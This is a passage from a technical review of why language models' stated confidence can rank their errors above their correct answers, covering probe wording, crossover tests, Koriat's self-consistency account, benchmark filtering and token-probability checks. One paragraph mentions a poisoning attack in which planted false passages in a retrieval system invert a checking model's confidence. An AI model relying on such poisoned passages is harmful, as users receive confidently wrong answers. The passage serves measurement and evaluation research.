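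The battery's free-text task gave a quarter credit for declining, so if we ignore the option of a hint, declining was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was below 25%. R1 declined nearly all of those questions, though it was right on 98.7% of the battery's other questions, so the payoffs are unlikely to explain why it declined. The sample questions for the other tasks mention no payoffs. Each model's answers therefore depended on an assumed penalty for mistakes, and different assumptions could account for much of the variation between models.

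If higher confidence always goes with a higher share of correct answers, payoffs alone should not cause an inversion, because any fixed threshold keeps correct answers at least as often as errors. The threshold would have to vary between questions. For example, a model might withdraw correct answers about drug doses because a mistake could hurt someone, but keep wrong answers about film trivia because they would harm nobody. There is no documented case of this, but stating the same payoffs with every question would guard against it.

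### Asking before or after the answer

A model asked for its confidence before answering is judging the question, but one asked afterwards is judging a particular answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives typical prompts for both. In the first, the model is shown only the problem and asked to estimate its chance of success without solving it. In the second, it is shown the problem with its answer and asked for the probability that the answer is correct.

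*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before answering with confidence stated afterwards, on 1,800 questions in each of several subject areas. Confidence stated afterwards usually predicted correctness better, but the improvement was modest except in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal a mistake. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trained models to state their confidence first, and their AUROC was broadly similar to that of methods that answer first. Neither comparison suggests that the timing of the confidence question causes inverted confidence.

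A model's confidence also depends on whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's own or the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answers both ways and found that models were consistently more confident in those presented as their own. The difference was largest for a group of wrong answers, which had confidence near zero when attributed to the user and as high as 60% when attributed to the model. If one probe asks about "your answer" and another about "this answer", the evaluator could mistake this effect for an effect of the scale.

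### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering can raise a model's confidence in its errors without changing how right and wrong answers rank by confidence. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, ran seven models on the full MMLU benchmark twice, first having them reply with only a letter and then having them reason step by step before choosing one. Confidence was the probability of the chosen letter.

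All seven models were more confident after reasoning. Their confidence rose more on errors than on correct answers, but on average it remained higher on correct answers. The invented figures below show how both can be true.

| | Average confidence when correct | Average confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85% | 65% | 20 points |
| After reasoning | 97% | 90% | 7 points |

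Reasoning corrects some errors and leaves those that are hardest to correct, so a change in which questions the model gets wrong might explain part of such a shift. Fu and colleagues tested this by looking only at questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning. ECE still rose for all seven models, so the reasoning itself made their confidence less accurate. This is probably because the model chooses the letter after writing an argument for it. The letter's probability then partly measures how well the letter fits the argument, and the fit can be good even when the argument is wrong.

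Reasoning can make a model more or less committed to its answers. In Cacioli's battery, Qwen 80B kept 73% of its errors without reasoning and 96% with it. DeepSeek V3.2 withdrew 7% of its correct answers, while R1, the reasoning model, withdrew 95%. These are only two comparisons, and the DeepSeek models differ in more than reasoning, but they are a good reason to test with reasoning on and off if a reasoning model produced the original inversion.

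### A crossover test on fixed answers

In a crossover test, the model rates its confidence in the same answers under several probes. The questions, answers and grades stay the same, so if confidence is clearly higher for errors under one probe and for correct answers under another, the probes must have caused the difference. If the model generated new answers for each probe, changes in its answers would be mixed up with changes in its confidence.

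The evaluator first collects and grades one set of answers, ideally with about 100 errors. Then, in a separate conversation for each probe, the model sees a question with its earlier answer and responds to one of these:

- What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is correct?
- What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is incorrect?
- Rate your confidence in your answer from 0 to 100, where 0 means absolute certainty and 100 means no confidence at all.
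- Do you want to keep or withdraw your answer? A correct answer you keep earns one point, an error you keep loses one point, and a withdrawn answer earns nothing.

Every probe should describe the answer as the model's own and allow the same amount of reasoning. The evaluator should alternate the order of "keep" and "withdraw", save the raw replies, and subtract the second and third scores from 100 so that a higher score always means more confidence. The evaluator should also include a simple paraphrase of the first question, to show how much results vary with harmless changes in wording, and the original probe if its wording was different.

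The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern. "Right" means that AUROC is clearly above 0.5 after the subtraction, and "wrong" means that it is clearly below 0.5.

| Chance correct | Chance incorrect | Reversed scale | Keep or withdraw | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong | The model withdraws answers for reasons other than doubt |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Either | The model misses the negation |
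| Right | Right | Wrong | Either | The model ignores the scale's labels |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Either | The model gives better answers higher numbers, whatever the question |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | The model gives likely errors higher numbers, perhaps because it is rating difficulty |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The inversion came from the original wording or timing, or from luck |
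| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The wording is probably not the cause |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | None of these probes draws out useful information |

A change in AUROC from 0.48 under one probe to 0.53 under another is too small to call a reversal. To test the difference, the evaluator can bootstrap over questions and check whether the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The difference should also be larger than the one produced by the paraphrase. The evaluator should confirm a promising result on new questions, because anyone who tries enough wordings will eventually find one that seems to work.

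This test would be useful for the negative correlations in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Gemini 3.1 Pro was more confident when it was wrong about who had written a text, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 in Dai and Wang's experiments, so it evidently doesn't use confidence scales backwards in general. The authorship result also pools four experimental conditions, so the evaluator should compute AUROC within each one before running the crossover. If confidence is still higher for errors in every condition and under all four probes, the authorship questions themselves are the most likely cause.

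## Checking whether the test items mislead the model

An inversion that remains after the software audit and appears under every probe may still come from the test questions. Some questions are consensually wrong items, meaning that most people, or most samples from a single model, give the same wrong answer. For example, most people name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

The idea that such items can invert confidence comes from Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, who found the effect in people. In 1975 he asked participants to guess the meaning of words in languages they didn't know, for example by matching "tuun" and "luk" with "deep" and "shallow". They were right 58% of the time, a little better than chance. Their accuracy also rose with their confidence, from 54% for their least confident guesses to 66% for their most confident. This was more surprising, because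 it was hard to see how anyone could tell when a guess about an unfamiliar language was right.

Koriat repeated the experiment a year later with many word pairs that mislead most people. On those pairs, participants were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. He concluded that confidence depends on how consistently an answer comes to mind. The answer that comes to mind most consistently is usually correct, so confidence usually appears to reflect knowledge of the truth.

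### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, tested the idea on general knowledge. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 two-option questions and rated the chance that each answer was right, from 50% to 100%. Koriat deliberately included many questions that tend to lead people to a particular wrong answer. He classified a question as consensually correct or consensually wrong if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer, which would rarely happen by chance.

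| Questions | Number | Gamma between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensually correct | 35 | +0.47 |
| Consensually wrong | 13 | −0.24 |
| No clear majority | 57 | +0.04 |
| All | 105 | +0.24 |

On the consensually wrong questions, 29 of the 39 students with usable data were more confident when they were wrong. Students who knew more showed the same pattern as students who knew less, so it wasn't limited to people who were mostly guessing.

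After a short break, the students answered all the questions again. They repeated popular answers more often (86%) than unpopular ones (77%). Their original confidence had averaged 73% on answers they later repeated and 56% on answers they later changed. They also reached popular answers faster. Students can notice their own hesitation without knowing what anyone else chose, so hesitation could explain how their confidence matches the popularity of their answers.

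Students were more confident in popular answers than in unpopular ones, but the gap was smaller on misleading questions, where the popular answer was wrong. Koriat compared 13 questions of each type with majorities of similar size. The gap was 15.8 points when the popular answer was right and only 4.8 points when it was wrong. Some students who rejected a popular error may have done so because they knew the right answer. Confidence therefore seems to have depended partly on whether an answer was right, and not only on its popularity, but too weakly to prevent an inversion.

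### The self-consistency model

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains these results with a process that resembles a small opinion poll:

1. Each question has a pool of considerations, including facts, images and hunches, that people with similar experience largely share. Suppose 70% of the pool favours one answer.
2. A person who hears the question draws a small sample from the pool, perhaps seven considerations.
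3. Each consideration counts as one vote, and the person chooses the answer with more votes.
4. The more one-sided the vote, the more confident the person is. Koriat measures this as 1 − √(pq), where p and q are the shares of votes for the two answers. It runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote.

With these numbers, the person chooses the favoured answer 87% of the time. The favoured answer gets an average of 5.2 of the seven votes when it wins, while the other answer gets only 4.3 when it wins, because samples that go against the pool usually do so by a narrow margin. The favoured answer gets at least six votes in 33% of samples, compared with 0.4% for the other answer. The person will therefore tend to be more confident when giving the favoured answer. None of the four steps depends on which answer is true. The sample size of seven is a guess, but samples of five or nine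 give the same pattern.

The model also predicts how a person's confidence should vary when they answer the same question many times. Three students answered a set of 84 word-matching questions 20 times each, usually once a day. All three were more confident when they gave the answer they chose more often for a question, by 2 to 6 points on average. In another experiment, participants judged five times which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Koriat split the items by whether each participant usually got them right. Participants were more confident in their correct answers on items they usually got right, and more confident in their wrong answers on items they usually got wrong. An evaluator can therefore look for the same pattern in a single language model by sampling its answers repeatedly.

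### Sixteen experiments and a balanced test

*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments with two-option questions, 11 of them from Koriat's laboratory. The tasks included judging whether Toronto or Venice is farther north, predicting other people's preferences, and recognizing sentences from a list. In all 16, people were more confident in their correct answers than in their errors on ordinary items, but the reverse was true on misleading items. In two experiments, people got slightly more than half of the misleading items right, so an item may not need to fool a majority to produce an inversion.

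He then ran a new experiment in which 120 students answered 62 consensually correct and 62 consensually wrong items. The majorities were about the same size for both kinds of item.

| Items | Share of answers correct | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensually correct | 69% | 70% | 0.600 |
| Consensually wrong | 31% | 70% | 0.432 |
| All | 50% | 70% | 0.516 |

Average confidence was the same on both kinds of item, so the students seem not to have known which questions were misleading. When Koriat treated the popular answer as correct on every item, the overall AUROC rose from 0.516 to 0.591.

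For comparison, he used an earlier experiment with questions about European countries, which he had selected at random. In that experiment, confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.674, and popular from unpopular answers with an AUROC of 0.666. On ordinary questions, a person who only tracks how consistently an answer comes to mind can look almost exactly like a person who can detect errors.

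### How the mix of items sets the sign

A hypothetical model shows how much the mix of items alone can change the result. Each item has two options. The model chooses its favoured answer 80% of the time, with a confidence of 80, and the other answer 20% of the time, with a confidence of 60.

Suppose the favoured answer is right on 80% of the items. Then 64% of the model's answers are favoured and correct (0.8 × 0.8), and 4% are unfavoured and correct (0.2 × 0.2). The average confidence of a correct answer is (64 × 80 + 4 × 60)/68 = 78.8. The errors divide equally between favoured and unfavoured answers, so their average confidence is 70. The second column repeats the calculation for a test where the favoured answer is right on 30% of the items.

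| | Favoured answer right on 80% of items | Favoured answer right on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 38% |
| Average confidence when correct | 78.8 | 72.6 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 70.0 | 78.1 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The model follows the same rule on both tests, but its confidence is useful on one and inverted on the other. The switch happens when the favoured answer is right on exactly half the items, where average confidence is 76 for both correct answers and errors. This threshold stays at half however often the model chooses its favoured answer, as long as it sometimes chooses the other one.

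The flip happens at one half only because the model's preference is equally strong on every item. If its preference is weaker on the items it tends to get wrong, it will be less confident in its errors, and the signal can stay useful even on a test where the model gets most items wrong.

### Agreement and accuracy in language models

That happened in the largest audit of how often a model agrees with itself, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). Ding collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Fifty-three students on a graduate course each drew 50 answers per question, using four-option graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.

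High agreement did not reliably indicate a correct answer. On the science questions, the largest model had at least 80% agreement in 77% of the sets of 50 answers. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those sets, compared with 52% of all sets, so selecting for high agreement barely reduced the error rate. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every student who tested it, with at least 80% agreement and no more than 30% of its answers correct.

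Even so, higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all 12 sets of results, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model's most common answer was right on only 17% of the mathematics questions, yet the correlation there was still 0.31. Wrong answers in mathematics can also vary more, because the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. A hard test is therefore not enough to explain an inversion, because the wrong answers must also get about as much agreement as the right ones.

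When wrong answers agree across samples, drawing more samples is unlikely to expose them. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of the runs in Ding's data to estimate which wrong answers the model tends to give to each question, then calculated how much agreement that tendency would produce in another run. It accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong science answers and 59% to 78% on wrong mathematics answers. For five open-weight models, it accounted for nearly all of the agreement. So a model's most common wrong answer to a question is mostly a stable feature of how it responds to that question. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports that all three further samples supported the wrong answer in four of the DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

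These results don't show whether a model's reported confidence follows its agreement. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, provide the most direct evidence on this question. They trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. They then compared each model's predictions with its actual accuracy and with its consistency, meaning how strongly its probability was concentrated on one option, right or wrong.

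On medical topics absent from the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy of guessing. On arithmetic questions, its predictions correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model could learn which kinds it got wrong. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again.

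A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is far from an inversion, but the same predictions would mislead badly on a test made up of questions that the model reliably gets wrong. The experiment has two limits as evidence for Koriat's account. It concerns confidence after special training, and without that training the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. The models also gave only one prediction per question, before answering, so the experiment can't show whether they would be more confident in their usual answer than in an unusual one.

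False information in the prompt can have a similar effect to a misleading question. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a model that checked answers against cited passages had a confidence AUROC of 0.21 when nothing screened out false passages planted by attackers, apparently because its confidence measured how well the passages supported each answer. Pressure from a user can also make confidence less reliable. In *Not One Belief*, the AUROC of a confidence estimate taken from inside the model fell from 0.848 to 0.649 after a user argued with the model, because the estimate then followed the answer the model kept.

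### Three texts that run against stereotype

The negative correlations in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* are the clearest candidates for this effect in recent models. In July 2026, Brianne Lee gave six models three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" She asked them to match the answers to a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and to give a confidence for each match. The answers contradict stereotypes. The 17-year-old writes formally about happiness as a concept with many interpretations, while the 45-year-old wants season tickets to the hockey.

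| Model | Share correct with no added context | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | +0.015 |

Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o fit Koriat's account because they were usually wrong and were more confident when they were wrong. With no added context, GPT-4o attributed the 17-year-old's text to the 28-year-old in 25 of 42 sessions and to the right person in 8.

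Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit the explanation that confidence simply follows a model's usual answer. It was right 76% of the time with no added context, and right about the 17-year-old's text in 12 of 17 sessions, so its correlation should have been positive under that explanation. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and had almost no correlation, but its confidence varied so little that a relationship would have been hard to detect.

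The correlations also treat dependent results as independent. Each session produced three matches, and the models had to use each label exactly once, so one mistake forced another. Lee allowed for this in the accuracy tests but not in the correlations. In the worst case, each session counts as a single observation. Gemini's p-value would then rise from 0.04 to about 0.25, while Grok's would be about 0.02 and GPT-4o's about 0.002. Gemini's negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but the other two are harder to dismiss.

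The study's main weakness as evidence of inversion is that it has only three texts, which more sessions would not fix. If a model is surest about the hockey text and usually gets it wrong, that alone could make the correlation negative, even if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers about each text. The correlations also pool four versions of the task. One version described the texts as coming from a college biology final, and another reminded the model that people adapt their writing to their audience. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 61% to 89% across the four, so a difference in confidence between versions could also have affected its correlation.

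The released data should permit a better test. According to Lee's description, they have one row per text per session, so an evaluator could compare confidence in right and wrong matches of the same text under the same version of the task. One version alone would provide too few matches for a precise estimate. For example, GPT-4o's 8 correct and 34 wrong matches of the 17-year-old's text would give an AUROC with a margin of error of about 0.22 either way. Combining the comparisons across versions would narrow that margin.

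Koriat's account predicts that GPT-4o will be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones on texts it usually gets wrong, and the reverse on texts it usually gets right. If it is more confident in its wrong answers on both kinds of text, the texts alone don't explain the inverted confidence.

### How benchmarks collect misleading questions

People who write test questions tend to pick misleading ones without meaning to. In two experiments that Koriat cites, people answered 53% and 56% of informally chosen questions correctly, compared with 72% and 75% of questions that researchers drew at random from a defined set.

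Benchmark developers sometimes go further and keep only questions that a model has answered wrongly. For example, they could start with 1,000 questions on which the invented model above has a favoured answer that is right 80% of the time. They could keep only those it gets wrong on a first attempt, then only those it also gets wrong on a second, and test the same model again on what remains.

| Questions kept | Number | Favoured answer right | AUROC on new answers |
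|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Wrong on the first attempt | 320 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Wrong on both attempts | 160 | 20% | 0.28 |

One round of filtering makes a useful signal look uninformative, and a second makes it look strongly inverted. A benchmark filtered with one model can also mislead another if the two share misconceptions. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 46 science questions. Both models got 15 wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as many as expected from their general preferences among the options.

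Filtering also raises the share of questions with faulty answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed six of Ding's 46 questions. On one of them, the key was B and all four models chose D, so the key may be wrong.

The right mix of questions depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To predict how well a confidence filter will work in use, the evaluator needs a random sample of the questions that users ask. But such a sample may contain too few of the model's misconceptions to show whether the model recognizes them, so testing for that requires enough consensually wrong items to examine separately.

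### Whether a model should recognize its misconceptions

A sceptic could object that blaming the questions excuses the model too easily. Low confidence is supposed to signal likely errors, including those that come from common misconceptions. A well-informed person knows that many people get Australia's capital wrong and takes extra care with the question. A language model has probably been trained on many lists of common misconceptions and could similarly lower its confidence on such questions.

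The main reply, from Yax and colleagues, is that a model has no direct access to the truth and its training text contains false statements as well as true ones. It may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case nothing inside the model distinguishes the two. Asking it to reflect or answer again would then produce the same belief.

This reply works only where the model has no evidence against its error, which varies by question. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) gives some reason to think such evidence can be detected. Qwen3-8B generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 questions and separately rated how likely each was to be right. Its total confidence across the candidates tended to be higher on questions it got wrong. A model that assigns high confidence to several incompatible answers evidently can't identify the right one,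 and an evaluator can detect this even if the model's confidence in its chosen answer is high.

However, this method detects ignorance better than it detects misconceptions. A model that confidently identifies Sydney as the capital would reject Canberra and Melbourne, so its total confidence would look normal. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors of this kind, in which 15 further samples all agree with the model's original wrong answer. Summarizing that work, Zhang and colleagues report that such errors are no less common in larger models and that four families of error-detection methods have difficulty detecting them.

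Outside feedback can supply the missing evidence. The arithmetic results from Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to expect failure on questions it reliably gets wrong if its training included similar questions with known answers. Without such feedback, an inversion that appears only on consensually wrong items is mainly evidence that the model's knowledge of those items is wrong. It is evidence of poor self-assessment only if the model had usable evidence of its error and stayed confident anyway.

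### Splitting the test by the model's usual answer

An evaluator can check for Koriat's pattern by splitting the questions according to the model's own usual answer:

1. Ask each question 20 times in separate conversations, collecting an answer and a confidence each time. Use the same sampling settings as the deployed system. If the questions are multiple-choice, shuffle the options, because a model may favour a position. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56% of them.
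2. Use ten of the answers to find the model's usual answer, and require at least eight to agree. Analyse questions with no clear majority separately.
3. Sort the remaining questions by whether the usual answer is right. Check the answer key for every question on which it seems to be wrong.
4. In the other ten answers, compare the confidence of right and wrong answers to the same question. Compute AUROC from these pairs for each group, and bootstrap over whole questions because repeated answers are not independent.

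Using separate answers for sorting and testing keeps a single chance result from affecting both. The number of unusual answers limits the test's precision. If a group has 100 questions with ten test answers each, and the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, about 100 of the 1,000 test answers will be unusual.

| Usual answer right | Usual answer wrong | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
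| More confident when correct | More confident when wrong | Confidence follows the model's usual answer, and the mix of questions sets the overall direction |
| More confident when correct | More confident when correct | The model can recognize some of its errors, and the overall inversion came from differences between questions |
| More confident when wrong | More confident when wrong | The mix of questions is not the cause, and self-assessment becomes the main suspect |
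| No clear difference | No clear difference | Confidence depends on the question and hardly at all on the answer |

A question that the model always answers the same way contributes no pairs, and for an accurate model such questions may make up most of the test. The evaluator can still compare these questions with each other, as Koriat did when he matched items by the size of the majority. If the model is less confident on questions it always gets wrong than on questions it always gets right, its confidence reflects more than how consistently it answers. Koriat's results on this point are mixed. In the balanced test of 2018, average confidence in the popular answer was 72% when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, but on the matched questions of 2008 the gap was 7 or 8 points.

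If the results match the first row, the evaluator should measure AUROC again on a random sample of questions from real use. If AUROC is now clearly above 0.5, the inversion was specific to the original test. If it is still below 0.5, users ask enough misleading questions to invert the signal in practice, and the system should not use confidence to decide which answers to release.

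## Checking whether self-assessment itself has failed

If an inversion remains after the evaluator has checked the software, the wording and the test items, the main suspected cause is the model's self-assessment. The evaluator can investigate this by comparing the confidence the model reports with a second measure of its confidence in the same answers.

Suppose a model gives 400 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and its stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.40. If the token probabilities of those answers have an AUROC of 0.70, the model had information that helped separate correct answers from errors, but its stated confidence reversed the order. If the token probabilities also have an AUROC of 0.40, the model already tended to give its errors higher probability before it was asked for its confidence. With 100 errors, chance moves AUROC by only about 0.06 either way, so both 0.40 and 0.70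 would be clearly different from the chance level of 0.50.

| AUROC of the second signal | AUROC of the report | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | The model forms or expresses its judgement wrongly |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | The model has false beliefs about the items |
| Near 0.5 | Below 0.5 | The second signal is too weak to decide |
| Above 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The report loses information but doesn't reverse it |

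Both signals must cover the same answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and an internal measure. The three signals had almost equal pooled calibration errors, from 0.036 to 0.043, but each error was calculated on a different set of questions. The study therefore also compares the signals on only the questions that had all three.

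A model's expressed confidence can match its other signals and still be inverted. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines "faithful calibration" as agreement between expressed and intrinsic confidence, regardless of whether the answer is right. A model with higher intrinsic confidence in its errors than in its correct answers can therefore be perfectly faithful, as long as its expressed confidence follows the same pattern.

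### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are the easiest second signal to collect if the developer makes them available. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 (Phi-3-Mini) and 0.70 (GPT-4o). The probability of the chosen answer letter had a higher AUROC for every model, between 0.70 (GPT-3.5) and 0.87 (GPT-4o). Stated confidence therefore left out information that the token probabilities contained, but it was not inverted for any model. Token probabilities can also be weak. Phi-3-Mini's had an AUROC of only 0.56 on questions from mainland China.

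A token probability measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to the alternatives. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether that preference behaves like an ideal observer's confidence. One of their three perceptual tasks was to choose which of two image patches had higher contrast. An ideal observer gets an easy item wrong only when noise pushes the evidence slightly past the decision boundary, so its confidence in that error is low. As items get easier, its confidence should rise on correct choices and fall on errors. Qwen 2.5 7B showed this pattern in all three tasks. In complex visual reasoning, token probabilities still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. Token probabilities are therefore easiest to interpret on simple choices.

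Token probabilities also can't reflect a model's later judgement that its answer is wrong. If a model always outputs its most probable answer, that answer had the highest probability when the model chose it, even if the model then judges it wrong.

Reasoning models often give the final answer letter a probability close to 1 because they have already argued for that answer. For some question sets, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* therefore measured this probability at an earlier point. For Gemini 3 Flash on hard graduate-level questions, the probability had an AUROC of about 0.52 when 95% of the reasoning was complete and 0.58 at the end, compared with 0.63 for stated confidence. A weak token-probability signal in a reasoning model is poor evidence that the model lacks information about its errors.

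### Repeated sampling

Confidence can also be measured without access to probabilities by sampling repeatedly and calculating agreement, the share of repeated answers that match the one being tested. An error that the model always repeats gets full agreement, so if agreement and the model's stated confidence are both higher for errors than for correct answers, the likely cause is a stable false belief.

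It is easy to let the answer key leak into this measure. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared several signals for Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of probability over the first token | 0.701 |
| Classifiers trained on internal activations | 0.619 to 0.837 |
| Number of correct answers in ten samples | 0.999 |

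The last figure mostly shows that the model tends to get a given question either always right or always wrong. It looks like near-perfect self-knowledge, but counting the correct answers requires the answer key. In a separate set of 2,000 questions, all ten samples were right on 48% and all ten were wrong on 36%. When all ten are wrong, the model might give the same error every time or ten different ones, and we can distinguish these cases only by measuring agreement among the answers without the key.

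### Classifiers trained on internal activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can record the activations for graded answers and train a simple classifier on them to predict which answers are correct. The evaluator needs to test the classifier on separate questions, since it could have memorized the training answers.

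If some internal quantity is higher for errors than for correct answers, a classifier trained on those questions learns a negative weight for it and still scores above 0.5. For example, if the classifier's only input were a reported confidence with an AUROC of 0.40, it would learn to reverse it and score 0.60. A classifier AUROC of 0.80 therefore shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that the model favoured its correct answers. A better design is to train the classifier on ordinary questions, where reported confidence is higher for correct answers than for errors, and apply it unchanged to the suspect questions.

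The classifier may also find information that the model doesn't use. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that classifiers could predict correctness from activations at many positions in the text, including some where changing the activations had no effect on stated confidence. To show that the model uses the information, the evaluator has to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

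### Forming a judgement and expressing it

If a model's stated confidence is inverted but its token probabilities still help distinguish correct answers from errors, there are two possible explanations. The model may have evidence about its answer but not use it to judge the answer, or it may form a sound judgement and reverse it when producing a number. Token probabilities can't distinguish between these explanations because they show only that the evidence existed.

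False beliefs and poor self-assessment can also be hard to tell apart. Training that makes a model commit to a certain kind of answer could raise both the token probabilities of its wrong answers and its stated confidence in them. Both signals would then be inverted, even though the model might have had better information before that training.

A model's other behaviour can help show whether its self-assessment has failed. If it gives its errors high confidence ratings but withholds or corrects those answers when given the chance, it has probably judged them soundly and expressed that judgement badly in the ratings. Intervening on the model's activations can provide stronger evidence.

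### Confidence as readiness to commit

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind used both approaches in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, published in June 2026. Four models answered questions without reasoning first, then rated their answers. Only after that were they told that they had to send each answer to a user or abstain. One set of questions contained short factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice with four options each. The other contained ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

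The table gives the AUROC of each signal for two outcomes. For commitment, AUROC is the chance that an answer the model later sends has higher confidence than one it withholds.

| Questions and model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: commitment | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
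| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 235B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

In all eight rows, stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Token probabilities showed no consistent difference. The prompt for the commit-or-abstain decision included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Models abstained less often without this warning, but the pattern remained.

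The gap between the AUROC for commitment and the AUROC for correctness doesn't by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and commits to every answer in the first group and none in the second. Its confidence has an AUROC of 1.00 for commitment but 0.70 for correctness, because 10 answers in the first group are wrong and 60 in the second are right.

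Kumaran's residual analysis addresses this problem by using only the part of stated confidence that a regression on token probability couldn't explain. This remainder predicted commitment in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It would have predicted nothing if stated confidence were only a noisy version of the evidence in the token probabilities. For correctness, the median AUROC was 0.49, with a range of 0.40 to 0.58.

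The values below 0.5 are at least partly a by-product of the method, although Kumaran treats them as an active reversal, in which the extra component of confidence is higher on errors. Many answers have the same stated confidence, and among those the extra component is highest where the token probability is lowest. Answers with low token probabilities are more often wrong, so the extra component tends to be higher on errors even if the model never stated higher confidence in them.

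The numerical ratings show this clearly. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers, so its remainder ranked answers in almost exactly the reverse order of token probability. The remainder's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, close to the 0.21 expected from reversing token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.79. This criticism doesn't undermine the finding about commitment, because subtracting token probability should make the remainder worse at predicting commitment.

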